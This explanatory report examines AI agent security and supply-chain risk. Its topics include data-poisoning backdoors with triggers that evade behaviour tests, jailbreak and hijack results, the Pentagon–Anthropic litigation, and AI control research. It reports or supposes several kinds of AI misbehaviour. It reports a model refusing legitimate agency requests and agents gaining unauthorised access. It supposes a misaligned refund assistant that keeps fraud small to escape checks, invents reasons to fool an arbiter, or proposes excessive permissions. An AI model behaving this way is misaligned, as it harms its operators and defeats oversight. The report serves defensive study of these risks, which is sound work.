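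Even an accurate count of incidents wouldn't give a rate, because hardly anyone publishes the number of uneventful runs. Anthropic is an exception. Its first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Many of those runs may never have had it, so the rate among runs that were online could be much higher.

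The clearest evidence of misalignment comes from AI companies that keep their models' reasoning and have searched it for signs of misalignment. A business that uses another company's model sees the model's replies and tool calls, and investigates when a customer complains. If its assistant did something misaligned, the business would probably record it as a mistake.

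## When is a model's origin treated as a threat?

A business that can't tell why its model misbehaved can still ask where the model came from and who handled it along the way. Companies already ask this about other components they buy, so model tampering fits easily into ordinary supply-chain security, and OWASP has entries for it.

Suppose the recruiting firm stops renting its model and downloads one from Hugging Face. An attacker could have hidden code in the file, the danger developers warned each other about with pickle. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models of this kind and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. The attacker could also have changed the weights of a well-known model and uploaded the copy under a similar name. Or they could have planted text on web pages that the model's maker later collected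 as training data, for example by buying expired domains that a public dataset still links to.

Hidden code is ordinary malware, and the firm can avoid most of it by using a file format that stores only numbers. Altered weights and poisoned data are harder to deal with because they can create a backdoor, which might make the model give top marks to any CV that contains a particular odd phrase.

### What a developer can check

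| Target of the tampering | If the developer downloads the model | If the developer rents it |
|---|---|---|
| The file, so that it runs code | Scan the file, or use a safer format | No check possible, though the code would run on the supplier's computers |
| The weights, after release | Compare the file with the maker's original | Compare replies with the original's, if the original is public |
| The training data | Test the model, and inspect the data if the maker publishes it | Test the model, and inspect the data if the maker publishes it |

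A developer who rents a model can't be sure which model is answering. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that rented out Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. In 11 of the 31 services tested, the replies differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. A company might compress a model to save money, so the difference isn't evidence of tampering, but the customers presumably didn't know about it.

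Customers can run the audit's test themselves. It compares a sample of replies from the service, about ten per prompt, with a sample from the public weights, and it typically caught a distortion about 77% of the time. Customers of a closed model have no public weights, so they can only compare the service's current replies with its past ones, which may reveal that something has changed but not what.

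A perfect match between a copy's outputs and the original model's doesn't rule out a backdoor. The original may contain the same one, and a copy that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger will match the original on every other prompt. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers could adopt 20 of them without the provider's help. Cryptographic and hardware methods could prove which model had run, but none of the 20 was of either type.

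### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 such documents were enough.

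They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The researchers then gave the models 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the resulting text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while no attack succeeded with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

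A backdoor that produces gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but the same team also planted a more dangerous one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and rarely reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who almost guessed it would probably still miss the backdoor.

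The experiment undermines the idea that larger models are safer because they dilute poisoned data, but it doesn't show that anyone can backdoor a commercial product with 250 web pages. The attacker has to get those pages past the maker's data filters, and the largest model in the experiment is small by current standards. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from this early stage survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, and they consider earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

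### What behaviour tests can find

Suppose the recruiting firm tests its model on 1,000 old CVs, and the trigger phrase occurs by chance in one CV in 100,000. The probability that the test includes the phrase at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 1%

and an attacker who picks a nonsense phrase can make it practically zero. The firm might do better to adapt the dual-model pattern, so that a model from a different maker reduces each CV to a form and the scoring model never sees the phrase. The attacker would then probably need to tamper with both models, or find a trigger that fits in the form.

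Behaviour tests are much better at finding weaknesses that don't depend on a secret phrase. In September 2025 the US government published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, on 19 benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, ran the tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that:

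- agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task;
- the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models;
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

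In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This is a good reason for a developer to choose another model or restrict its tools. It shows that the models were easy to steer, but not that anyone had tampered with them. The political narratives may reflect deliberate choices in training, or the models may have absorbed them from Chinese text. NIST's summary doesn't mention any test for hidden triggers.

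It also doesn't give the underlying hijacking rates. A rate 12 times as high would be 6% if American agents obeyed 0.5% of the malicious instructions, but 60% if they obeyed 5%. Developers would need very different precautions in those two cases.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But tests of three models from one company, all now old, can't establish that about foreign AI in general. A developer could run the same tests on any model, and might reject an American one or accept a Chinese one.

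### Checking the maker instead

Many supply-chain measures don't test the model at all.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | The file is the one the signer released | Anything that went wrong before the signing |
| Component inventory | Which models, datasets and libraries a product uses | Whether any of them is safe |
| Approved-model list | Somebody at the company accepted the model | Whatever that person didn't check |
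| Ban by country of origin | The maker isn't based in a certain country | Tampering by anyone else |
| Behaviour tests | How the model responds to the test inputs | Responses to a trigger the testers don't know |

To sign a model, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key. The developer recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature, which won't match if an attacker has changed even one weight. This check detects an altered copy on a download site, but it doesn't detect a backdoor that 250 poisoned documents in the training data created before the maker signed the weights.

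An inventory is most useful after someone discovers a problem. When tampered versions of litellm appeared on PyPI, a company with a good inventory could have looked up which of its products used them.

An approved-model list may combine evidence from internal checks and company agreements, since the teams Rahman and colleagues described relied on both.

The best argument for banning models by country of origin is that tests can't rule out a backdoor, so a customer has to consider who might have wanted to plant one and which government could have ordered it. A ban can also keep confidential prompts away from a foreign supplier, which behaviour tests don't do, but a developer can get most of this benefit by downloading the model and running it on isolated machines. And attackers can poison public web pages from anywhere, so an American model could carry a backdoor that nobody at the company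 intended.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Apache Magpie's maintainers left malicious model providers out of their threat model. In March 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon designated the American model maker Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more typical for companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

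The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's contract terms, which prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

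Anthropic replied that it only supplies the finished model, can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter the model or shut it down once it is running. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new one before use. The government didn't rebut this evidence and shifted its argument from interference during an operation to the risk that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned update.

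A poisoned update is a more plausible threat. Anthropic controls its own training, so it could plant a backdoor without having to get documents past anyone's filters, and the backdoor could pass the Pentagon's tests. But any other model maker could do the same. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining question was whether the government trusted the company.

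The evidence of hostile intent was weak. A saboteur would be unlikely to start by arguing openly about contract terms for months, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here".

The Pentagon still had a legitimate worry about depending on Claude. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of the model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Nobody found any malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a similar refusal during a military operation could be dangerous whatever the reason. That risk would justify thorough testing and a second supplier, and perhaps dropping Anthropic, which the court agreed the Pentagon was free to do.

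### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had used two separate laws, so two courts reviewed its decision. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
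| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
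| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards, because of urgency |

The courts disagree less about how to define a risk than the results suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts disagree mainly about why the Pentagon acted and whether it had to act so quickly.

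The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Ignoring motive makes sense when setting limits such as the shop's cap on refunds, but less so when choosing between suppliers, because every maker shapes its model through training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have read "manipulate" to cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have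 to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that a government that dislikes a model can decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Declining to buy Claude wouldn't have removed it from Pentagon contractors' products, and the majority accepted that checking each contractor's uses would be slow and uncertain.

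The designation created a supply-chain problem for contractors who had built on Claude. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the restriction into current and future contracts. Developers who sell to a government therefore have reason to plan for losing access to a model even if it works well.

The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

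## Is treating the model as an adversary spreading?

The D.C. Circuit set Anthropic's motives aside when it decided whether the company was a risk. Security companies now treat agents in much the same way and call them "insiders", an old term for anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. In October 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced Microsoft products for containing agents.

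Some companies may have started treating models as adversaries, as headlines like that one suggest, but people use the same language for four different practices. Only two of them suppose that the model might want to do harm. The table shows what each practice would mean for the online shop.

| Practice | What the shop would do | Supposes harmful aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling agents insiders | Add the assistant to its list of people who could harm the business from within | No |
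| Limiting agents whatever the cause of harm | Cap each refund at $50 | No |
| Stating that the model may have harmful aims | Write in the threat model that the assistant may approve bad refunds on purpose and hide them | Yes |
| Testing the system on that assumption | Let something that is trying to steal take the assistant's place, and measure how much it gets | Yes |

The first practice is common, and the evidence gets thinner further down the table.

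### What security chiefs and Satya Nadella said

Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers at companies with over 1,000 staff. Of these officers, 78% include "AI agents and machine identities" in their definition of insider risk.

The wording makes the 78% hard to interpret. A machine identity is any account that software uses to log in, such as a nightly backup program's. A CISO who worried about stolen backup passwords and had never thought about language models could truthfully have said yes.

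Over the previous year, 95% of the companies had at least one insider incident with some link to AI agents or other autonomous systems. Pogorelec points out that this figure counts any link and doesn't measure how many incidents were serious. Among the 587 companies that had an insider incident, careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users made up 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse by the same groups 29%, and AI or autonomous systems 28%. The figures separate people's accidents from their deliberate acts but put everything involving AI in one category. They can't show whether the agents were steered, made mistakes or had aims of their own, and most of the CISOs probably didn't know.

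The survey's sponsor, Trellix, also has an interest in the result. It sells threat detection and data security, including protection against insiders, so it benefits when customers count more things as insiders. Its CISO used the survey to recommend that companies govern agents as "privileged identities" and build AI-run security operations. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong.

Other security companies have published similar material. Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report*, based on a survey of 725 IT and security professionals, is subtitled "The Year AI Became an Insider". According to Splunk's *The CISO Report*, 78% of 650 CISOs have created dedicated security teams for AI agents. This seems high, given that 52% of the companies in the Trellix survey have not implemented any insider-risk strategy. However, the samples differ, and some of the "dedicated teams" could be very small.

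These figures also each describe a single point in time, so they can't show that the label is spreading. In the Trellix survey, 89% of companies had increased their focus on insider risk over the past year, but that includes risk from human insiders. Human insiders are sometimes the main worry even when AI is involved. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) describes an O'Reilly survey in which security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks.

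Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is the best-known executive to use the label. The Queenslander's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026), a report from the Australian news agency AAP, quotes him telling a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney, "We need to treat some of these models as insider risk". He recorded the interview on 2 November, and the audience saw it on 18 November. Not all retellings keep the word "some". Neely's *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026), for example, presents the advice as applying to companies' AI models in general.

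Nadella had already explained the idea in a personal essay of 10 October, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He recommends treating models as insider risks, "Not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. This reasoning covers models that are mistaken, steered or tampered with. Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", so the essay clearly supports limiting agents but does not support the claim that they may have harmful aims.

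Some of Nadella's proposals would suit a model that secretly works against its owner. He says companies should "assume a model is compromised", keep tamper-proof records of what it does, and never let it be the only judge of its own work. A model that made only honest mistakes wouldn't tamper with its records. Nadella also wants companies to test the whole system continuously, including under attack. This is close to the fourth practice, but he doesn't specify testing with a model that is secretly working against its owner.

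Microsoft has a commercial interest too. Abdo's announcement came nine days after the essay, and Riley (2026) covered it the same day in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*.

Whether an agent is an insider or an outsider depends on whose system it is. The Queenslander gives an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government systems in June as an example of an *outside* threat, but the agent was an insider to whoever was running it. Pogorelec describes what seems to be the same case, in which an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal.

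### Access, intent and inherited risk

McDaniel (2026) makes the fullest case for the label in *AI Insider Threat*, published on 4 December by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed passwords and keys. McDaniel starts with standard definitions of an insider threat. The US cybersecurity agency CISA includes harm done "intentionally or unintentionally", NIST uses "wittingly or unwittingly", and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division added unintentional acts to its definition in 2017. Under all three, an insider threat requires only trusted access and the potential to do harm with it. McDaniel concludes that an agent qualifies regardless of its intent, because it has such access.

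This seems right, but the nightly backup program also has trusted access and could do great harm. If it is an insider too, the label barely distinguishes agents from other software. McDaniel then matches agents to three kinds of insider, the accidental, the negligent and the collusive. A collusive insider works with an outsider, so this category presumably includes a steered model. The three kinds don't include the malicious insider, such as a system administrator taking revenge on an employer.

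McDaniel also points out that an agent can act through any credential it finds, including keys left in configuration files, logs and open command-line sessions. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a refund tool with a $50 ceiling but leaves the payment company's master key in a file on the same server. If the assistant can read files and run commands, it can use the key to bypass the ceiling and refund any amount.

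Others object that none of this is new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren't creating security problems* describes how companies copy permissions from one employee to the next, let people keep their old access when they change jobs, and share files "temporarily" without ever reviewing them. Everyone at a company may have been able to open the salary spreadsheet for years without knowing where it was, but an agent can find it in seconds.

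That is a good explanation of why an agent with ordinary access might leak a company's data, but it leaves out that different actors use the same access differently. Suppose the shop replaces ten clerks who can issue refunds with ten copies of the assistant. The total access hasn't changed, so the old risk remains. But the assistant might obey white text hidden in an email, which a clerk wouldn't do. And an email that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others, while a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

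For most practical purposes, both arguments lead to the same conclusion: the shop should reduce its agents' access. If access is what makes agents insiders, this follows directly. If the problem is that agents inherit years of careless permissions, cleaning those up also reduces their access. Neither argument requires a view of the model's goals, so a developer can accept both, set the ceiling, and delete the master key without considering whether the assistant might be deceiving anyone.

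### How far companies limit their agents

Security chiefs seem to want such limits. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes them adding guardrails to stop agents with too much access from causing "unintended harm". The usual objection, reflected in the title, is that an agent with very little access isn't worth having.

Many companies have made little progress toward treating the model as an adversary. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside sales and project-tracking software often run on an employee's credentials and bypass the company's security controls. Such an agent starts with all of the employee's access, which is the opposite of least privilege. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, covers research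 from Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor. A company that can't reconstruct what an agent did will also struggle to find out whether its limits on the agent worked.

The Trellix survey shows a similar gap between how companies define insider risk and what they do about it. If 78% of companies include agents and machine identities in insider risk and 52% have no implemented strategy for insider risk, at least 30% (78 + 52 − 100) use the broader definition without an implemented strategy.

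People who build agents may have gone further than companies that use them in treating the model as an adversary. Nearly all the popular open-source agents that Dai and colleagues reviewed had some approval step, although nobody tested whether the steps worked.

### What defence papers assume about the model

Researchers who design defences usually have to state whom they trust, so their papers are better evidence of assumptions than a survey about "insider risk". Two papers from autumn 2026 put limits outside the model, but each leaves one place where a misaligned model could influence those limits.

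*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) protects coding agents by intercepting system calls, as Grith does. Fixed rules settle the routine calls. A second language model, the arbiter, judges how necessary each remaining call is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary the call seems, the more certain the arbiter has to be that it is safe. In one test, a tool that checked code changes also tried to delete a system password file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still finished its task.

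Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks. AgentBouncer reduced the number that succeeded from 338 (99.4%) without a defence to 36 (10.6%). The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with AgentBouncer as without it.

The paper's threat model trusts the user, the operating system and the model provider. It assumes the model is "not malicious" but is prone to misalignment, hallucination and manipulation. If misalignment means pursuing aims that nobody intended, this is an odd combination, since such aims could easily be harmful. Joos and Pradel seem to mean something milder. When AgentBouncer blocks a call, it tells the agent, partly so that the agent can notice its own misaligned behaviour and avoid it. A model that was hiding its aims would not need to be alerted to them, and could use the message to learn what gets blocked.

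Joos and Pradel name misalignment as a danger, but they tested the defence only against outside attackers, through four routes: injected instructions, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a poisoned code repository. The arbiter reads the agent's stated reason for each tool call, so a misaligned model could invent a convincing reason. The 340 attacks don't show how often that would work.

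Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, consider a narrower danger but trust the model less. The only adversary in their threat model is an outsider whose text steers a coding agent. Because the model reads that text, their system, CapScope, treats every tool call as an untrusted request. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent opens any project files, a separate model call sees only the user's request and the names of the files, and proposes the permissions that the task needs.
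2. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the maximum for the whole task.
3. When the main agent hands part of the job to a helper, the helper gets only the permissions for that part.
4. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the permissions of the agent that made it.

With CapScope, a helper that runs tests can't edit the source code, even if the test output contains an official-looking instruction to replace a security key. The attacker's action went through in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under each of three less restrictive arrangements. The extra security had little effect on bug fixing: the agents fixed the bug in 68 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 68 to 72 under the other arrangements.

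The check in step 4 would also stop a misaligned model from exceeding its permissions, but a model proposes those permissions in step 1. Bouras and colleagues protect that step by keeping outsiders' text out of it, which doesn't stop a misaligned model from proposing excessive permissions. The code in step 2 can reject an invalid proposal but can't easily detect an excessive one, and the paper acknowledges that the permissions may be too broad.

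Both gaps fall outside what the papers set out to defend against, so neither is a flaw in the papers. A developer would find such gaps only by testing as if the model were hostile. Aljumaily and colleagues came closer to such a test by simulating a fully compromised model, but it worked through a library of outsiders' attacks, whereas a misaligned model could invent its own.

### What governments advise

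A definition published by US agencies in October 2026 covers misaligned models fairly directly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, from NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" agents, the agencies' term for very capable AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

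A steered model therefore doesn't cause a control incident, because an adversary directed it. A mistaken or misaligned model can. A tampered model is harder to classify, since its hidden trigger may or may not count as a direction from whoever planted it. Most security guidance begins with an attacker, but this definition excludes attackers. Because it depends on who gave the instruction, it includes misaligned models without naming them and groups them with honest mistakes. The agencies generally describe systems that "do not act as intended or authorized". The word "rogue" appears in the headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

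*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the guidance the government's most detailed on securing the sandboxes where companies test models, which is where most of the 2026 intrusions began. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. A small company could still use several of the practices, such as keeping evidence, being able to shut the agent down, and checking the containment before restarting it.

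The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that use agents, especially in critical infrastructure and defence. It describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk work. On the dangers, it first notes that people can misuse agents, as they can other AI services, so its starting point is closer to ordinary security practice than the American definition is.

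### Why developers may stop at limits

Money and time are a weaker reason than they seem for refusing to limit agents. AgentBouncer adds 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task, which comes to 78 minutes of running time and 36 cents a day for a team that gives its agents 100 tasks a day. They are a better reason for not going further and testing against a hostile model. That takes skilled people, who have to think of ways to do harm within the limits and then repeat the work when the supplier changes the model.

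A daily cap of $1,000 on automatic refunds limits the shop's daily loss whatever the assistant's intent, so the shop may also reasonably think it has already dealt with the worst. But intent can affect how many days the loss continues. If staff check only large refunds, an assistant that deliberately kept its bad refunds small could go on for a month and cost the shop up to $30,000. Random checks would probably catch it much sooner at no extra cost, but the shop has little reason to switch to them unless it suspects that bad refunds could be deliberate.

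Developers can't entirely avoid relying on a model's provider. AgentBouncer's threat model assumes the provider is trustworthy, and Apache Magpie's excludes malicious providers. Yet an honest provider can unknowingly deliver a misaligned model, so trusting the provider isn't enough reason to trust the model. Nadella argues that a provider's assurances don't relieve customers of responsibility, and that no important outcome should depend on a single model. Avoiding that dependence is easier for Microsoft than for a shop, which would have to pay for and test a second model.

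**Lack of evidence** is probably the strongest reason. The clearest cases of misaligned behaviour come from AI companies' own tests, often with safeguards switched off. Few application developers can point to a case in their own product, and they might not recognise one if it occurred. Geller (2026) reports in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* that agents are becoming harder to secure because companies can't establish a baseline for their behaviour. A company that doesn't know what its agent normally does will rarely notice abnormal behaviour, so it won't collect the evidence that might change its mind.

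Lack of access limits what a developer can investigate. Nadella calls it "non-negotiable" that customers can read a model's reasoning, though he admits that the reasoning may not faithfully reflect what the model is doing. Microsoft may be able to get this access by negotiating, but the shop has to take what its supplier offers.

The shop could try the fourth practice on a small scale without access to the model's reasoning or weights. It could set up a copy of the system with no real money and ask the rented model to take as much as possible without staff noticing. If the model refuses, an employee could play the assistant for an afternoon, sending the kinds of refund request the model can send, while a colleague who doesn't know which are fraudulent runs the usual checks.

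## How does this practice relate to AI control research?

AI control researchers study how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are misaligned and try to cause harm. An employee who impersonates a dishonest refund assistant is doing a small version of this work. Application developers already use many of the limits these researchers recommend, but mostly to guard against a different adversary.

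### What AI control assumes

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* says AI companies' safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if their models are misaligned and deliberately try to defeat those measures. Redwood, a non-profit, coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to *AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET contrasts control with alignment, which tries to keep a model from having goals that would lead it to misbehave. Control is for cases where alignment has failed, perhaps without anyone noticing.

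Control researchers ask what would happen if a model were hostile, without having to believe that any particular model is. The shop's team similarly asked what would happen if the model did exactly what an attacker wrote. Control researchers also want the model to do useful work, because they could achieve safety alone by never running it.

CSET gives two main reasons why a model might covertly pursue unwanted goals. Training can produce such goals by accident, or somebody can sabotage the model, for example by poisoning its training data. Control is therefore mainly about misaligned and tampered models, though it can also reduce the harm from steered and mistaken ones.

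The need is most immediate inside AI companies, where agents work on the companies' own research. In June, Shah and Flynn (2026) announced in *Securing the future of AI agents* that Google DeepMind would treat its internal agents as potential "insider threats". Most of the problems flagged in the company's review of a million coding tasks came from agents that misread instructions or were overeager. Axios also reported this finding in *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*.

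### Adversaries, trust and evidence

| Question | Application developers, usually | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | An outsider who can get text in front of the model | The model itself |
| Which parts are trusted? | The provider, the operator and the software around the model, and often the model's intentions | The software around the model, its human overseers, and any checking model they have good reason to trust |
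| What counts as evidence of safety? | Known attacks fail, or a rule makes the harm impossible | The safeguards limit the harm even when something inside the system is trying to cause it |
| Who can act? | Whoever builds the application | Mostly the company that trained the model |

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) listed three kinds of risk: attacks through the data a model learns from or reads, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised more than 80 substantive replies, many of them from companies and trade associations. They found that the consensus top threat was indirect prompt injection, an attack by outsiders,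 even though NIST had also asked about misalignment.

Anthropic (2026) objected in its reply that the threat model in NIST's existing frameworks "does not include the agent itself". All seven examples in a guide to incident response begin with "an attacker". The draft of a 2024 document on generative AI mentioned misaligned goals, but the final version did not. The October 2026 definition of a "control incident" has since filled part of this gap.

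Anthropic's examples don't involve a hostile model. In one, an agent trying to help its user is barred from the HR system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it is allowed to read. An agent with its own aims could do the same thing with the same permissions, and the access log could look identical.

The security paper closest to AI control is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere. It treats the model as an untrusted component and "neither assumes nor excludes" misalignment. Its trusted components are the operating system, the isolation software, the written policy and the program that checks each action against the policy. That program has to withstand attacks by the model itself, just as an operating system has to withstand hostile software.

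The two fields disagree more about whether a language model can do the checking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects checks by a model as a basis for guarantees, because nobody can specify exactly which actions the checking model will allow. Control researchers often use a model as one check among several, since people can't read everything that thousands of agents produce. They then need good reason to believe that the checking model has no unintended aims. The computer scientist Dawn Song warned Axios that oversight breaks down if the checking model protects the model it is supposed to check.

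Application developers and AI control researchers also interpret failed attempts differently. Suppose a shop's AI assistant asks to refund $4,000 for a kettle, and the refund tool blocks the request. Under the definition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this is not a security violation, because the refund never happened. Someone who suspected the model's aims would treat the request as a warning and check what else the assistant did that day.

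Rules have an advantage as evidence. If the shop removes an action from the assistant's list of permitted actions, and the enforcement works, the shop can know without running the model that the change can't make any other harmful action possible.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned, that an aligned model always passes a certain test, and that a misaligned one passes 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is

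0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%

so the test has told the shop almost nothing. If misaligned models passed only 10% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. The shop has no way of knowing which kind of test it has.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that no test before release can detect a misaligned agent of this kind, because by definition it behaves correctly under evaluation. That definition makes the claim true but not very informative. The 2026 intrusions happened during tests, and two of the companies judged their models' behaviour misaligned, so tests can catch some misaligned behaviour.

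Control researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing the safeguards instead of the model's character. They assume that the model is hostile and measure how much harm gets through. The result depends on how good the simulated adversary is, though, because a more capable model might find a weakness the testers missed.

### The refund assistant with a misaligned model

Suppose training left the shop's assistant with an aim that nobody intended. No outsider is manipulating it, and every email it receives comes from an honest customer.

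| Limit | What happens if the model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| At most $50 a refund and $1,000 a day, enforced by the refund tool | Holds |
| Refunds only on the signed-in customer's orders, to the original card | Holds |
| Isolation from the shop's other systems | Holds, unless it has a flaw or somebody left a payment key within reach |
| Records written by the refund tool | Hold, if the assistant can't edit them |
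| Approval by staff | Holds if staff check the order themselves, but not if they rely on the assistant's account of it |
| One model reads the email and fills in a form for another | Keeps strangers' text away from the tools, but the reading model can fill in the form falsely |
| Filter for hostile emails | Does nothing, because no email is hostile |
| An instruction to ask staff before doing anything unusual | Depends entirely on the model's good faith |

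A one-sentence instruction to ask first is easy to add, but it is a poor safeguard, even with a well-meaning model, if it gives different results on different runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar instruction on models from three families. Each model was told to require approval before any dangerous action, and judged 150 cases five times. The paper warns that a single run "is not a measurement", and concludes that if the model can't be the boundary, developers have to build one around it.

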